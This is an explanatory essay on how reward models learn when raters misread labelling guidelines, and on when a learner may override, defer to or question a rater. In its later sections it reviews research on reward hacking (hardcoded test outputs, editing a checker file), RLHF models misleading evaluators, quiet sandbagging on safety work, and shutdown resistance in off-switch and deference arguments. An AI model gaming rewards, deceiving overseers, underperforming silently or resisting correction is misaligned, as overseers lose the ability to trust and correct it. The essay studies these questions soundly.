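Model judges are the cheapest source of new labels. Peng and colleagues needed about 500 hours of skilled human work to label their 2,458 items. Rao and Callison-Burch paid between about $2 and $20 for each of their three main language models to judge 5,003 items. Training raters makes human labels more expensive. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues paid $7.50 per person in their training experiment and $3.75 in their rewording experiment, which took about half as long without the lessons. Modelling the rater costs little if the developer already has the labels and knows who gave them.

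All three approaches depend on knowing what the authors intended. To correct a rater, someone must notice the misreading and know the right answer. A model judge needs guidelines that state that intention, and some gold items to check its reading. A hidden-reading model also needs a list of plausible misreadings.

| Cause of the surprising label | Correct the rater | Use a model judge | Model the rater |
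|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Helps little | Makes fewer slips | Averages slips out |
| Misreading | Works if someone notices it | Avoids the rater's misreading but may add another | Works if the list includes that reading |
| False belief about the output | Works if someone supplies the fact | Works if the judge knows the fact | Works with a model of that belief |
| Ambiguous guideline | Raters may ask about it | Judge picks a reading | May reveal a split but can't settle it |
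| Deliberate disagreement | May suppress it | Leaves no record of it | May mistake it for a misreading |

A developer can combine these approaches. A model judge, or a simple character count, suits rules that the authors have settled, such as the one about length. Trained raters are a better choice where people know something the judge doesn't, and modelling is most useful for old labels whose raters have left. The last row of the table is a reason to keep some people involved even when a judge is cheaper and more accurate. A rater who used to teach may object to a bad rule, while a judge that follows it correctly will give the developer no reason to reconsider it.

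## What do language models learn when feedback contradicts the instructions?

Training pushes a reward model towards whatever best predicts the raters' labels, even if most of the raters have misread the guidelines. The length rule shows how strong that push is. In the earlier example with 60% misreading, 44% of labels favour the shorter answer. A reward model that has learned these proportions has an average loss per label of

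−(0.44 ln 0.44 + 0.56 ln 0.56) = 0.69.

A reward model that has learned the intended rule expects the shorter answer to win 80% of the time, as it would if every rater understood. On the same labels, its loss is

−(0.44 ln 0.80 + 0.56 ln 0.20) = 1.00.

| What the reward model predicts | Loss if 30% misread the rule | Loss if 60% misread the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The pooled labels as given | 0.66 | 0.69 |
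| The labels the authors intended | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Each rater's own reading, if it knows who gave each label | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A difference of 0.31 per label adds up quickly. Suppose a learner compares only the first two possibilities and starts at a million to one in favour of the intended rule. With 60% misreading, about 44 labels would bring it to even odds on average.

The model in the last row has the lowest loss because it learns how each rater understood the rule. But it still models the raters, so it learns both readings, and the loss does not favor the intended one.

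### Reporting the truth or predicting the judge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a more general version of this problem. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show after each plan it considers. Some plans keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it but tamper with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. The system has to account for the tampering to predict the picture correctly, so in some sense it knows about the tampering, and the developers want it to tell them.

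They therefore train a "reporter" to answer questions about what happened, using human answers in cases simple enough for people to judge. Training could produce a direct translator, which reports what the system knows, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the video would say. The two give the same answers whenever people are right. Wrong answers in the training data favour the human simulator, which copies them and so gets a lower loss than the direct translator.

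A reward model that predicts misread labels is like the human simulator, but the comparison isn't exact. The system has already worked out the diamond's location, while the reward model may have no information about the intended meaning of "shorter", since in the basic recipe it isn't given the guidelines.

Christiano and his co-authors don't think labelling errors are the main obstacle. Even with perfect labels, the two reporters would have the same loss, and training might still produce the simulator. They suggest that developers could tolerate errors by penalising an answer only when a person is confident that it's wrong, training an AI critic to point out how the person might be mistaken, or rechecking the few examples with an unusual influence on the result. A learner that needs fewer examples can tolerate a higher error rate. If 10,000 were enough to find the honest reporter, an error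 rate well below one in 10,000 would do no harm.

Most of these remedies suit rare mistakes better than a shared misreading. A rater who reads the length rule backwards is confident, and if 60% of raters make the same mistake, their labels won't stand out. The labels from raters who understood the rule might look like the ones to recheck. The critic seems more promising, provided it can quote the guideline to the rater.

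### Students that outperform their teachers

These arguments are about what would minimise the loss. Real training uses limited data, stops early and starts from a pretrained model, so the result may be different.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI. They wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and they used a small language model in place of the people. They first trained the small model on correct labels, then had it label new examples, with all its mistakes. They trained a much larger model on those labels and compared it with a copy trained on correct ones. Their measure was

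share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is that of the large model trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

The students nearly always beat their teachers. On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest teachers, but sometimes more than 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. Students did worst on the data OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models, where they usually recovered about 10% and rarely more than 20%.

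The students also copied some of their teachers' errors, often agreeing with the teacher on more test items than the teacher had got right. In the reward-modelling task, when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap on this task and about 15 more on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels. Burns and his co-authors point out that with unlimited data, ordinary training should make the student imitate the teacher perfectly and recover none of the gap.

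Results improved when the loss included a term that rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when the teacher disagreed. On the language tasks, with the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median recovery rose from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes.

This is encouraging for errors of ability, but less so for misread guidelines. A large model may already be able to classify a review as positive or negative, so a weak teacher's labels only have to elicit that ability. But it can't infer from general knowledge whether a particular company prefers short answers. If it already tends to favor long ones, a loss that rewards confidence could strengthen the misreading.

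A rater's misreading may also be easier to copy than a small model's mistakes. In the experiment by Burns and colleagues, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, perhaps because a small model's mistakes are irregular and hard to predict. A misreading such as "prefer the fuller answer" is a simple rule that any language model can learn. Burns and colleagues also warn that future systems will probably be good at representing human behaviour, which could make it harder to stop them from imitating a human supervisor's errors.

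Later theory mostly supports this caution. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) discusses a bound of the form

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (disagreement between them − ε).

Apart from the correction ε, a student is only sure to improve on its teacher to the extent that it disagrees with the teacher's labels, so a student that reproduces a misreading perfectly gains nothing. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) advises against training the student for too long. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) argues that a teacher's accuracy doesn't determine how useful its labels are, because students inherit some errors more than others. For example, a careless rater and one who has misread a rule could be equally accurate, but a student is more likely to learn the misreading than the careless mistakes.

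*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) comes closer to the problem of a shared misreading by studying teachers with systematic biases. It proposes retraining the student on the examples the student is most confident about. That could help if the student has only partly learned the bias, but a student that had fully learned a reversed length rule would presumably be most confident about examples where the lengths differ most.

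#### A method that models the teacher's errors

Recovery rates have since improved sharply in small experiments. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a model with half a billion parameters to train one with four billion to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning existing methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 97%. The agents could submit predictions for scoring without limit, which made it easier to overfit the test, but their best method also worked on mathematics and programming data.

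Another of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, is especially relevant to misreading because it estimates the teacher's error rates, much as Dawid and Skene did for their observers. Here the rates can vary from item to item, depending on features such as the teacher's confidence. The method combines these rates with the large model's own prediction to calculate which label is probably correct. It relies mostly on the large model where the teacher seems unreliable.

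When raters misread the guidelines, the large model would need to judge answers by the guidelines rather than by its own preferences. Even without that complication, the method didn't transfer well to a realistic setting. When the researchers tried it on helpfulness data with Claude Sonnet 4 and their production training system, the score rose by only half a point, which was within the noise. They think the model's initial preferences were too weak to correct the labels, and that asking it to reason before choosing might help.

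A model that has learned to give wrong answers may still represent the right ones internally. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers could still usually read the correct answer from the models' internal activity. A developer might use this method to check for false beliefs about outputs. It would be less useful for the length rule unless the model had some representation of what the guidelines' authors wanted.

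### When the reward favours what the instructions forbid

The conflict between feedback and instructions is clearer in programming. Developers often reward a model when its program passes a set of tests, and the model may learn to cheat, for example by writing the expected outputs directly into the program. Researchers call this reward hacking. The tests are like a rater who misreads the guidelines, because they lead to the model being rewarded for something the developer didn't want.

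In an experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), reinforcement learning on coding tasks led a model to cheat 49.8% of the time under the prompt used in training and 53.6% of the time under a prompt that explicitly forbade cheating. What the model had learned from the reward evidently affected its behavior more than the new instruction did.

The prohibition appeared only during testing. If it had also appeared during training, the reward would have taught the model to cheat despite it. Something similar could happen if a developer added the guidelines to a reward model's input. Suppose every training pair carried the instruction "prefer the shorter", but 56% of the labels favoured the longer answer. The reward model would learn that the longer answer usually wins under this instruction. Adding the guidelines helps only if most of the labels follow them, or if something else stops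 the labels from changing how the model interprets them.

### Changing the instruction to fit the labels

Developers can also resolve the contradiction by changing the instruction instead of the feedback. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) took training examples that showed an unwanted behaviour and added a request for that behaviour to each prompt. They trained the model on the altered examples and then tested it without the request. The idea is that the model learns to behave badly when asked, instead of in general.

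They tried this on four kinds of data:

| Model | Unwanted lesson in the data | Added request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B | Write code that passes only the visible test | Make the code work only on that test | Less cheating; with two of four wordings, more correct programs than before training |
| Llama 3 8B | Give high scores to restaurant reviews that mention ambience | Score those reviews higher | The best wording recovered most of the lost accuracy |
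| Gemma 2B | Agree with the user's answer to a maths problem | Behave as if the user is right | Less agreement with wrong answers, usually with slightly worse maths |
| Qwen 2 7B | Write persuasive but abusive replies | Write a mean or harassing reply | Less abuse with four of five wordings |

In the programming and restaurant experiments, every inoculating request worked better than leaving the training prompts unchanged and telling the model to behave properly at test time.

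The restaurant experiment is the closest to a misread guideline, because the labels followed a simple but wrong rule. Requests that described the rule precisely worked better than vague ones, and requests that named the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, did much worse. A developer would therefore need to know what the misreading was. Small changes in wording could also matter. In the maths experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" instead of "Behave".

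In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the model answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. In another experiment, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without the added instruction, the model learned to answer in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they added the Spanish instruction to the Spanish half only, the model reliably answered in French.

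The researchers suggest that the added instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. Their follow-up experiments fit this explanation. For example, a prompt about an invented character worked only after they had taught the model what that character was like.

#### Two groups of raters, two instructions

The mixture of Spanish and French resembles a dataset from two groups of raters who understood a rule differently. If the developer has worked out which raters have the length rule backwards, perhaps with a hidden-reading model, the developer could add "prefer the fuller" to the pairs those raters labelled and "prefer the shorter" to everyone else's. Then 80% of the labels in each group would match the instruction. A reward model that follows the given instruction would have a loss of 0.50, the lowest in the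 table at the start of this section, and training would no longer favor learning the misreading as a general preference. The developer would always use "prefer the shorter" when scoring new answers.

This would leave the raters' labels unchanged, and their judgements about correctness would still count. But it extrapolates from experiments that trained models on finished answers, not on comparisons between answers, so someone would need to test it. It also wouldn't identify the misreaders or show which group was right.

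The developer might also blame a rater who made no mistake. Wichers and colleagues tested something similar by adding inoculating requests to data that didn't contain the unwanted behaviour. Performance on the tasks themselves didn't drop significantly, although the model trained on Reddit replies became worse at following instructions in general. This suggests that blaming a few raters wrongly might do little damage.

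Reinforcement learning can produce the same split between training and use. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models had to reach a target number by arithmetic but could also alter the file that checked their work. When the training prompt pointed out this loophole, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated nearly 100% of the time. They almost stopped cheating once the researchers removed the hint.

Inoculation doesn't always work so well. Wichers and his co-authors found that requests which made the untrained model misbehave more were usually better at inoculating it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they tested. In the fifth, none of the requests made the model cheat before training, so they couldn't be compared this way. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation requests often fail to produce the behaviour at all, possibly because models refuse harmful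 requests. "Prefer the fuller" should at least avoid that problem, since it is harmless. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that another approach, training a model on invented documents, didn't prevent the wider misbehaviour that reward hacking can cause.

An inoculated model can also still produce the unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt such as "You write insecure code" could make one misbehave well beyond programming. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports more selective results from including a small set of clean examples without the inoculating request, but the models still misbehaved when asked to. That would be a serious weakness in a model trained on malicious code, but it might be convenient in a reward model, because a developer who later decided to favour fuller answers could just change the instruction. Gold items could supply the clean examples for training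 the reward model.

### Raters who are deceived about the output

A system can also learn the wrong thing from raters who understand their instructions. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They then had people judge whether 250 outputs from each model were correct. The 35 people judging answers had three minutes per answer, and the ten students judging programs had ten minutes per program.

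For the stories, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on general chat preferences and one on people's judgements of this task. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because their evaluators tended to check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

| Task | Rise in human approval after training | Evaluators' error rate before training | Evaluators' error rate after training |
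|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. Evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers about the stories before training with the task-specific reward and 65.1% afterwards. The trained question-answering model made up evidence or chose misleading quotations, and the trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read.

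The researchers presented this as something that ordinary RLHF does by accident. Others who had hoped to build on the work later examined the code and concluded that the training wasn't ordinary. The stories were about 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), but the model being trained received only the first few hundred, usually too few to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could only reward answers that sounded convincing. When the critics reran the experiment with the general reward model, they gave both models the whole story, used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose to about 70%, and training no longer raised the reward while lowering accuracy.

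The missing text explains only part of the result. When the critics shortened the stories again and kept their other changes, accuracy was much lower, but it still didn't fall as the reward rose. The critics didn't repeat the human evaluations or correct the programming experiment, in which about 30% of the problem descriptions had been cut short. The original researchers replied that many developers shorten their inputs, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitated judges who don't have time to read it. That is a reasonable way to study poorly informed judges, but the original paper didn't mention either choice. The result is also weak evidence about what happens when developers give their models enough information.

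Even if the original result had held up, it would have been about evaluators misjudging outputs, not misreading guidelines. Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators more for correct judgements, and the evaluators knew they were supposed to pick out correct answers. More time or the relevant passage could have helped them, whereas a rater who has the length rule backwards would use the extra time to pick the longer answer more reliably.

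Systems would learn different things from these two kinds of mistake. When a rater's false belief raises a system's ratings, the system does better if its errors are hard to find, so further training can make the raters less accurate. A system that is rewarded because raters misread a length rule only has to write longer answers, and it gains nothing by hiding their length.

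## When may a system act on its guess that the rater is confused?

A system that suspects a rater is confused can learn from the rater's labels as they are, reverse the ones it distrusts, or ask someone. The choice matters more now that AI agents help train other models, because an agent told to clean up a dataset could reverse thousands of labels before anyone looked at them.

### Second-guessing an order

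Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied this choice with a simple game. A person supervises a robot, and both want the same thing, but only the person knows what it is. In each round, the person orders an action and the robot then does whatever it chooses. An action's reward is a weighted sum of its features, and the robot doesn't know the weights. The person is Boltzmann-rational, so the probability of an order is proportional to exp(reward/β). (A low β means a reliable person in this formula, the reverse of the convention in the earlier sections.)

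One robot obeys every order. Another infers the weights from all the orders so far and takes the action that looks best under them, even if the person has just ordered something else. The researchers call the difference the autonomy advantage:

autonomy advantage = average of (reward of the robot's action − reward of the ordered action).

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that a robot does at least as well on average, in every round, as one that always obeys, provided that its assumptions about the person are correct and it acts on its average estimate of the weights in the person's reward function. This is because obeying is always one of its options, and it picks the option with the highest expected reward. To do better than the obedient robot, it has to disobey sometimes. As the orders accumulate, it ends up following only the ones that are right. Its advantage over the obedient robot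 eventually becomes larger with an unreliable person than with a reliable one, although it takes longer to learn from the unreliable person.

Suppose a supervisor who understands the length rule orders the shorter answer in 80% of pairs and mistakenly orders the longer one in the rest. An obedient system gives the shorter answer 80% of the time, while a system that infers the rule will soon give it every time, disobeying a fifth of its orders.

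If the supervisor has the rule backwards and the system allows only for slips, the system infers that longer answers are better and gives the longer one every time. The obedient system does better, because it gives the shorter answer in the 20% of pairs where the supervisor slips.

Milli and colleagues found a similar reversal when the robot's model left out some of the features the person cared about. In their simulations, such a robot disobeyed too often and could earn less than an obedient one. For example, a learner whose model includes only length and correctness might treat a rater's choice of the longer paracetamol answer, with its warning about cold remedies, as a mistake. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient than necessary, but it still earned more than the robot that always obeyed.

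As in Skalse and Abate's results, a wrong β does no harm if the robot uses the weights that best fit the orders (the maximum likelihood estimate), but it can do harm if the robot combines the orders with prior beliefs about the weights.

### Testing for a missing feature

The researchers also gave the robot a way to check its own model. When the robot has received only one order, some set of weights would usually make that order the best choice, and a robot that uses the best-fitting weights will obey it. The exception is an order that would not be the best choice under any weights.

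The robot therefore starts with a trial period in which it obeys every order. For each one, it works out whether it would have obeyed if that had been the first order it ever received. If the answer is nearly always yes, it can start to use its own judgement. If not, its model is probably missing something, and it should go on obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, a robot that ran this test earned more reward than one that didn't when its model was missing features, and about as much when it wasn't.

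Suppose a rater picks a 100-word answer over 50-word and 200-word answers that are otherwise equally good. A preference for longer or shorter answers would not explain that choice. A learner that considers only those two preferences would fail the test, and it should treat the failure as a sign that its model may be missing something, perhaps that an answer can be too short.

The test is much less useful when raters compare only two answers. If the answers differ in some feature the learner knows about, there are weights that favour either one, so the learner always passes. It would pass even with a supervisor who had the length rule backwards, because wanting longer answers is a possible goal.

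Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. The same seems right for systems that learn from raters, since we know so little about how often raters misread guidelines.

### Explaining away a correction

A system that can attribute a correction to the rater's confusion can do so even when the correction is right. The learner in the earlier calculation was 95% sure what the guidelines meant and assumed that one rater in ten has such a rule backwards. It gave a 68% probability that a rater who kept picking longer answers was confused.

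But the learner may be wrong instead. The rule may have changed last month, and the learner may have an old copy of the guidelines. Its calculation would be the same, so it would still give a 68% probability that the rater was confused. That figure would be 92% if the learner had been 99% sure of its own reading, and if it had been completely sure, no correction could have changed that reading.

The rater can't fix this by repeating the correction, because more labels of the same kind would leave the probability at 68%.

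A second person would make much more difference. If another rater, who learned the guidelines separately, also keeps picking longer answers, a misreading explains the pattern only if both raters misread the rule. The odds of a misreading then fall from 0.095:0.045 to 0.0095:0.0405, a probability of 19%. This calculation assumes that the raters' misreadings are independent, so two raters from the same earlier job would count for less.

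### Would a robot let a confused person switch it off?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks when a robot has a reason to let a person overrule it. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the person, but it doesn't know *U*. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

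Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 70% chance of being worth 1 and a 30% chance of being worth −1. Acting at once is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. Waiting is worth 0.7 if the person always decides correctly, because they stop the robot whenever the action is bad. If they decide wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth

0.7(1 − *e*) − 0.3*e* = 0.7 − *e*.

The robot should therefore wait if *e* is less than 0.3, which is the robot's own chance of being wrong. It should still wait for a person who makes a mistake 20% of the time. But if the person has the goal backwards, and so decides wrongly 80% of the time, the value of waiting falls to −0.1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off than to wait.

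The paper gives a more general formula for a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*:

incentive to wait = *σ*² × E[π′(*U*)] − |*μ*| × P(correction).

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the person lets the robot go ahead, and π′(*U*) is how fast that probability rises as the action gets better. In a correction, the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot's incentive to wait is stronger when it is less certain and the person's decisions depend more on whether the action is good. If the person tends to approve worse actions more often than better ones, E[π′(*U*)] is negative, and the robot has no reason to wait.

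A robot should sometimes ignore people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. But the same reasoning would lead a robot to ignore an adult it had wrongly classed as confused. The danger, as *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) summarises it, is that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain of what the person wants and knows the person to be irrational.

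Designers can't solve this just by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with too little confidence was willing to accept correction but produced less value, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

### When the system has nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about *U* only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) built a broader objection, the "problem of fully updated deference", on this possibility. His article, *updated deference*, begins with an AI that is unsure of its goal and believes that people know more about it. Such an AI seems to have a good reason to let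 people shut it down. But it might do better still by staying on, learning all it can from people and then pursuing the goal itself. After that it would have no further reason to defer, and if it could foresee this, it would have a reason to resist being shut down now.

That would be fine if the AI were sure to learn the right goal. But if its way of learning from people is flawed, it could study them indefinitely and still reach the wrong conclusion. In his blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Scott Alexander imagines an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. When people try to shut it down, it asks them what the colour is, and once they say red, it kills them all and makes red paperclips.

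Yudkowsky argues that trying to remedy this by making the AI believe that watching people won't settle its uncertainty would defeat the purpose. If what people do carries no information about the goal, the AI has no reason to expect them to pursue it better than it would. And an AI that can't learn any more will act on the average of the possibilities it still considers, much as if that average had always been its fixed goal.

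Alexander put the argument to Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, and published his replies. Russell said that an AI should never be absolutely certain of something false, and that such certainty could arise only if its designers had given the truth a probability of zero. He added that an AI with a very slightly wrong goal might still do far more for people than they could do for themselves. He also pointed out that staying on to observe is itself an action, so an uncertain AI would have reason to ask permission for it unless it was guaranteed to be harmless.

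Yudkowsky answered that an AI can stop learning while it is still uncertain, if it expects that further evidence won't help. He also thinks any learning rule people currently know how to write down would end up far from human values. Alexander concluded that the two men mainly disagreed about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of people that nobody could correct.

A milder version of this can happen with raters. The length rule has few plausible readings, and a developer can easily give each some probability, as Russell would want. But that helps only if the evidence can distinguish between them, and labels alone can't. A learner that has used up its other evidence and is still at 68% will have to act on that estimate, which is close to what Yudkowsky describes. The stakes are much lower here, because a developer can retrain a reward model that has made the wrong inference, provided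 someone notices. Yudkowsky and Russell were arguing about systems that might be able to stop people from switching them off.

### Defer, override or ask

Whether the learner should act on that 68% chance that the rater is confused depends on how bad its mistakes would be. Suppose that accepting a label from a confused rater carries a loss of 1, and overriding a rater who was right carries a loss of 5. Asking the people who wrote the guidelines carries a loss of 0.1 and gets the correct answer. The expected loss is then 0.68 × 1 = 0.68 for deferring to the rater, 0.32 × 5 = 1.6 for overriding, and 0.1 for asking.

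| Probability that the rater is confused | Defer | Override | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 4.75 | 0.10 | Defer |
| 68% | 0.68 | 1.60 | 0.10 | Ask |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.10 | Ask |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Override |

With these losses, deferring has the lowest expected loss when the probability of confusion is below 10%, overriding does when it is above 98%, and asking does in between. If nobody is available to answer, the learner should defer until that probability reaches 5/6, or about 83%.

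The penalties for the two mistakes are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If both penalties were 1 and nobody could answer the learner's questions, it should override the rater whenever the probability that the rater is confused is above 50%, so 68% would be enough. But there are good reasons to treat a wrong override as the worse mistake. It throws away a correction the learner needed, and the learner will probably do the same with the rater's other labels. If the learner wrongly defers, someone may still find and fix the bad label it keeps.

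The penalty for asking can be as low as 0.1 because one answer can settle how to read all of a rater's labels about length. A question takes up more of someone's time than a single label does, but if its penalty equals that of wrongly accepting ten labels, and the answer applies to a hundred, the penalty is 0.1 per label.

Even if one answer in ten were wrong, asking and then acting on the answer would have an expected loss of 0.1 + 0.1 × (0.68 + 1.6) = 0.33, still about half that of deferring. However, if the learner asks the rater instead of the authors, it needs a question that a rater who misread the guidelines would answer differently from one who was right.

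Overriding above 98% is safe only if the learner can trust its own probabilities. Suppose it calculates a 99% chance that the rater is confused but assigns a 10% chance to its model of raters being worthless. If the model is worthless, the learner can use only the general rate of misreading, which is 10% in this example. Its overall probability of confusion should therefore be 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.10, or about 90%. This is below the 98% threshold, so it should ask. A learner with realistic doubts about its model should rarely override a rater without checking.

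These sums suit raters who are standing in for the designers, not raters who have the authority to decide, as on Coyne's representative panel.

### Saying so openly

A system that departs from its instructions can still let people stop it. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that a machine should give reasons whenever it refuses an order, and that people should often be able to override the refusal. They would let a user who accepts liability insist on an order that the machine considers dangerous to the user, unethical or even illegal, but not when other people could get hurt. For example, the operator of an industrial robot couldn't insist on an order that endangered nearby workers, who haven't agreed to the risk.

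They don't list the user's confusion as a separate reason for refusing. Refusals based on it seem to belong with those that people can override, since the user may know something the machine doesn't. In a labelling project, the system could report that it had interpreted 300 of a rater's labels as following "prefer the fuller", show a few examples and let the guideline authors reject that interpretation.

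Developers have started to publish rules about this for their own models. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, announced a new version of the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI wants its models to understand people's intentions and not just their instructions, while staying faithful to human oversight. According to the Model Spec, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The model may point out something the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. The same applies to instructions from developers and from OpenAI.

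*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a news report from 日本時事新聞, describes an example from the Spec that poses almost the same choice between deferring, overriding and asking. A user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. The rules forbid both placing the order without comment and flatly refusing. The model should ask whether the user means to make an exception or would like to wait a little before deciding. This is sensible, but the case is easy because asking takes almost no effort. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. A harder one might involve an old dataset whose raters and guideline writers have all left, so the system can't ask them what they meant.

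The Spec is stricter about oversight. According to 日本時事新聞, it requires the model to accept correction and shutdown from people with the authority to order them, because the model's judgement can be wrong even when it is confident. The model must not hide relevant information or obstruct a correction, and it should raise any disagreement through legitimate channels. This would rule out ignoring a legitimate correction because the model has privately concluded that the rater is confused. However, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

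Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, takes a similar position on oversight: when Claude's aims conflict, it should generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. The constitution mostly explains its reasons instead of listing rules, and Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character with the Spec's rules of action. Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 leaves less room for a model to act on its own interpretation. It ranks human control above finishing a task and says models should fail a task rather than work around the rules. Under that code, a model that suspected a misreading would hand the labels back unfinished if it couldn't get permission to reinterpret them.

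All three documents are mainly about models at work rather than the mathematics of reward learning, but they would cover an AI agent that cleans up a dataset or judges answers in place of raters. If the agent reports that some labels look like misreadings, the developer can check whether the raters or the agent misread the guidelines. If it silently reverses them, the dataset will look consistent and the developer may never know there was anything to check. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, when openly refusing would arguably have been right for many of the tasks.

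## How could confusion-aware reward learning be validated?

Developers usually test a reward model by holding back some of the labels and checking how well the model predicts them. This is the wrong test for a method meant to correct for a misreading, because the held-back labels contain the misreading too. If 60% of raters have the length rule backwards, a model that always picks the longer answer will match 56% of the held-back labels, while a model that follows the rule as intended will match only 44%.

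*The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) reports an experiment of this kind. Researchers put the same labelling errors into the training and validation data, and the models still seemed to perform well when a quarter of the labels were wrong. More capable models can make the problem worse. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) describes earlier research in which such models reproduced the systematic errors in their training labels. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) cites evidence that test sets full of errors can lead developers to choose the worse model.

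Held-back labels are still useful for testing a hidden-reading model. If the model doesn't predict them better than a standard reward model does, it probably hasn't found the groups of raters it was designed to find.

### Recovery and false attribution

A better test measures agreement with the labels that the guideline authors intended. The formula that Burns and colleagues used for student models adapts easily:

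recovery rate = (method − standard) / (ceiling − standard),

where each term is the share of labels that match the authors' intention. "Standard" takes the raters' labels at face value, "method" uses the labels as the new method reinterprets them, and "ceiling" is the share we would expect if every rater understood the rule and followed it.

A method can get a high recovery rate by treating all disagreement as confusion. Suppose that 70 of 100 raters follow the length rule, 20 misread it as its opposite, and 10 understand it but reject it. All of them also make careless errors on 20% of their labels. Without correction, 62% of the labels match the intended rule. Reversing only the misreaders' labels raises this to 74%. A cruder method that also reverses the dissenters' labels reaches the ceiling of 80%. The crude method therefore has a recovery rate of 100%, compared with 67% for the accurate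 one.

We need another number to show what the crude method got wrong:

false-attribution rate = dissenters whom the method calls confused / all dissenters,

where a dissenter is a rater who understands the guidelines and disagrees with them. The crude method's false-attribution rate is 100%, and the accurate method's is 0%. Researchers should report this rate beside the recovery rate. They should also calculate recovery only on the labels of raters who really did misread the guidelines, so that a method gains nothing by overruling dissenters. A developer whose raters are standing in for the designers may still want to overrule them, but should know that this is what the system is doing.

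The number of wrong accusations depends on how common dissent is as well as on the false-attribution rate. If there are 10 misreaders and 30 dissenters, a method that catches 90% of the misreaders and mistakes 20% of the dissenters for misreaders will flag 15 people, six of them wrongly.

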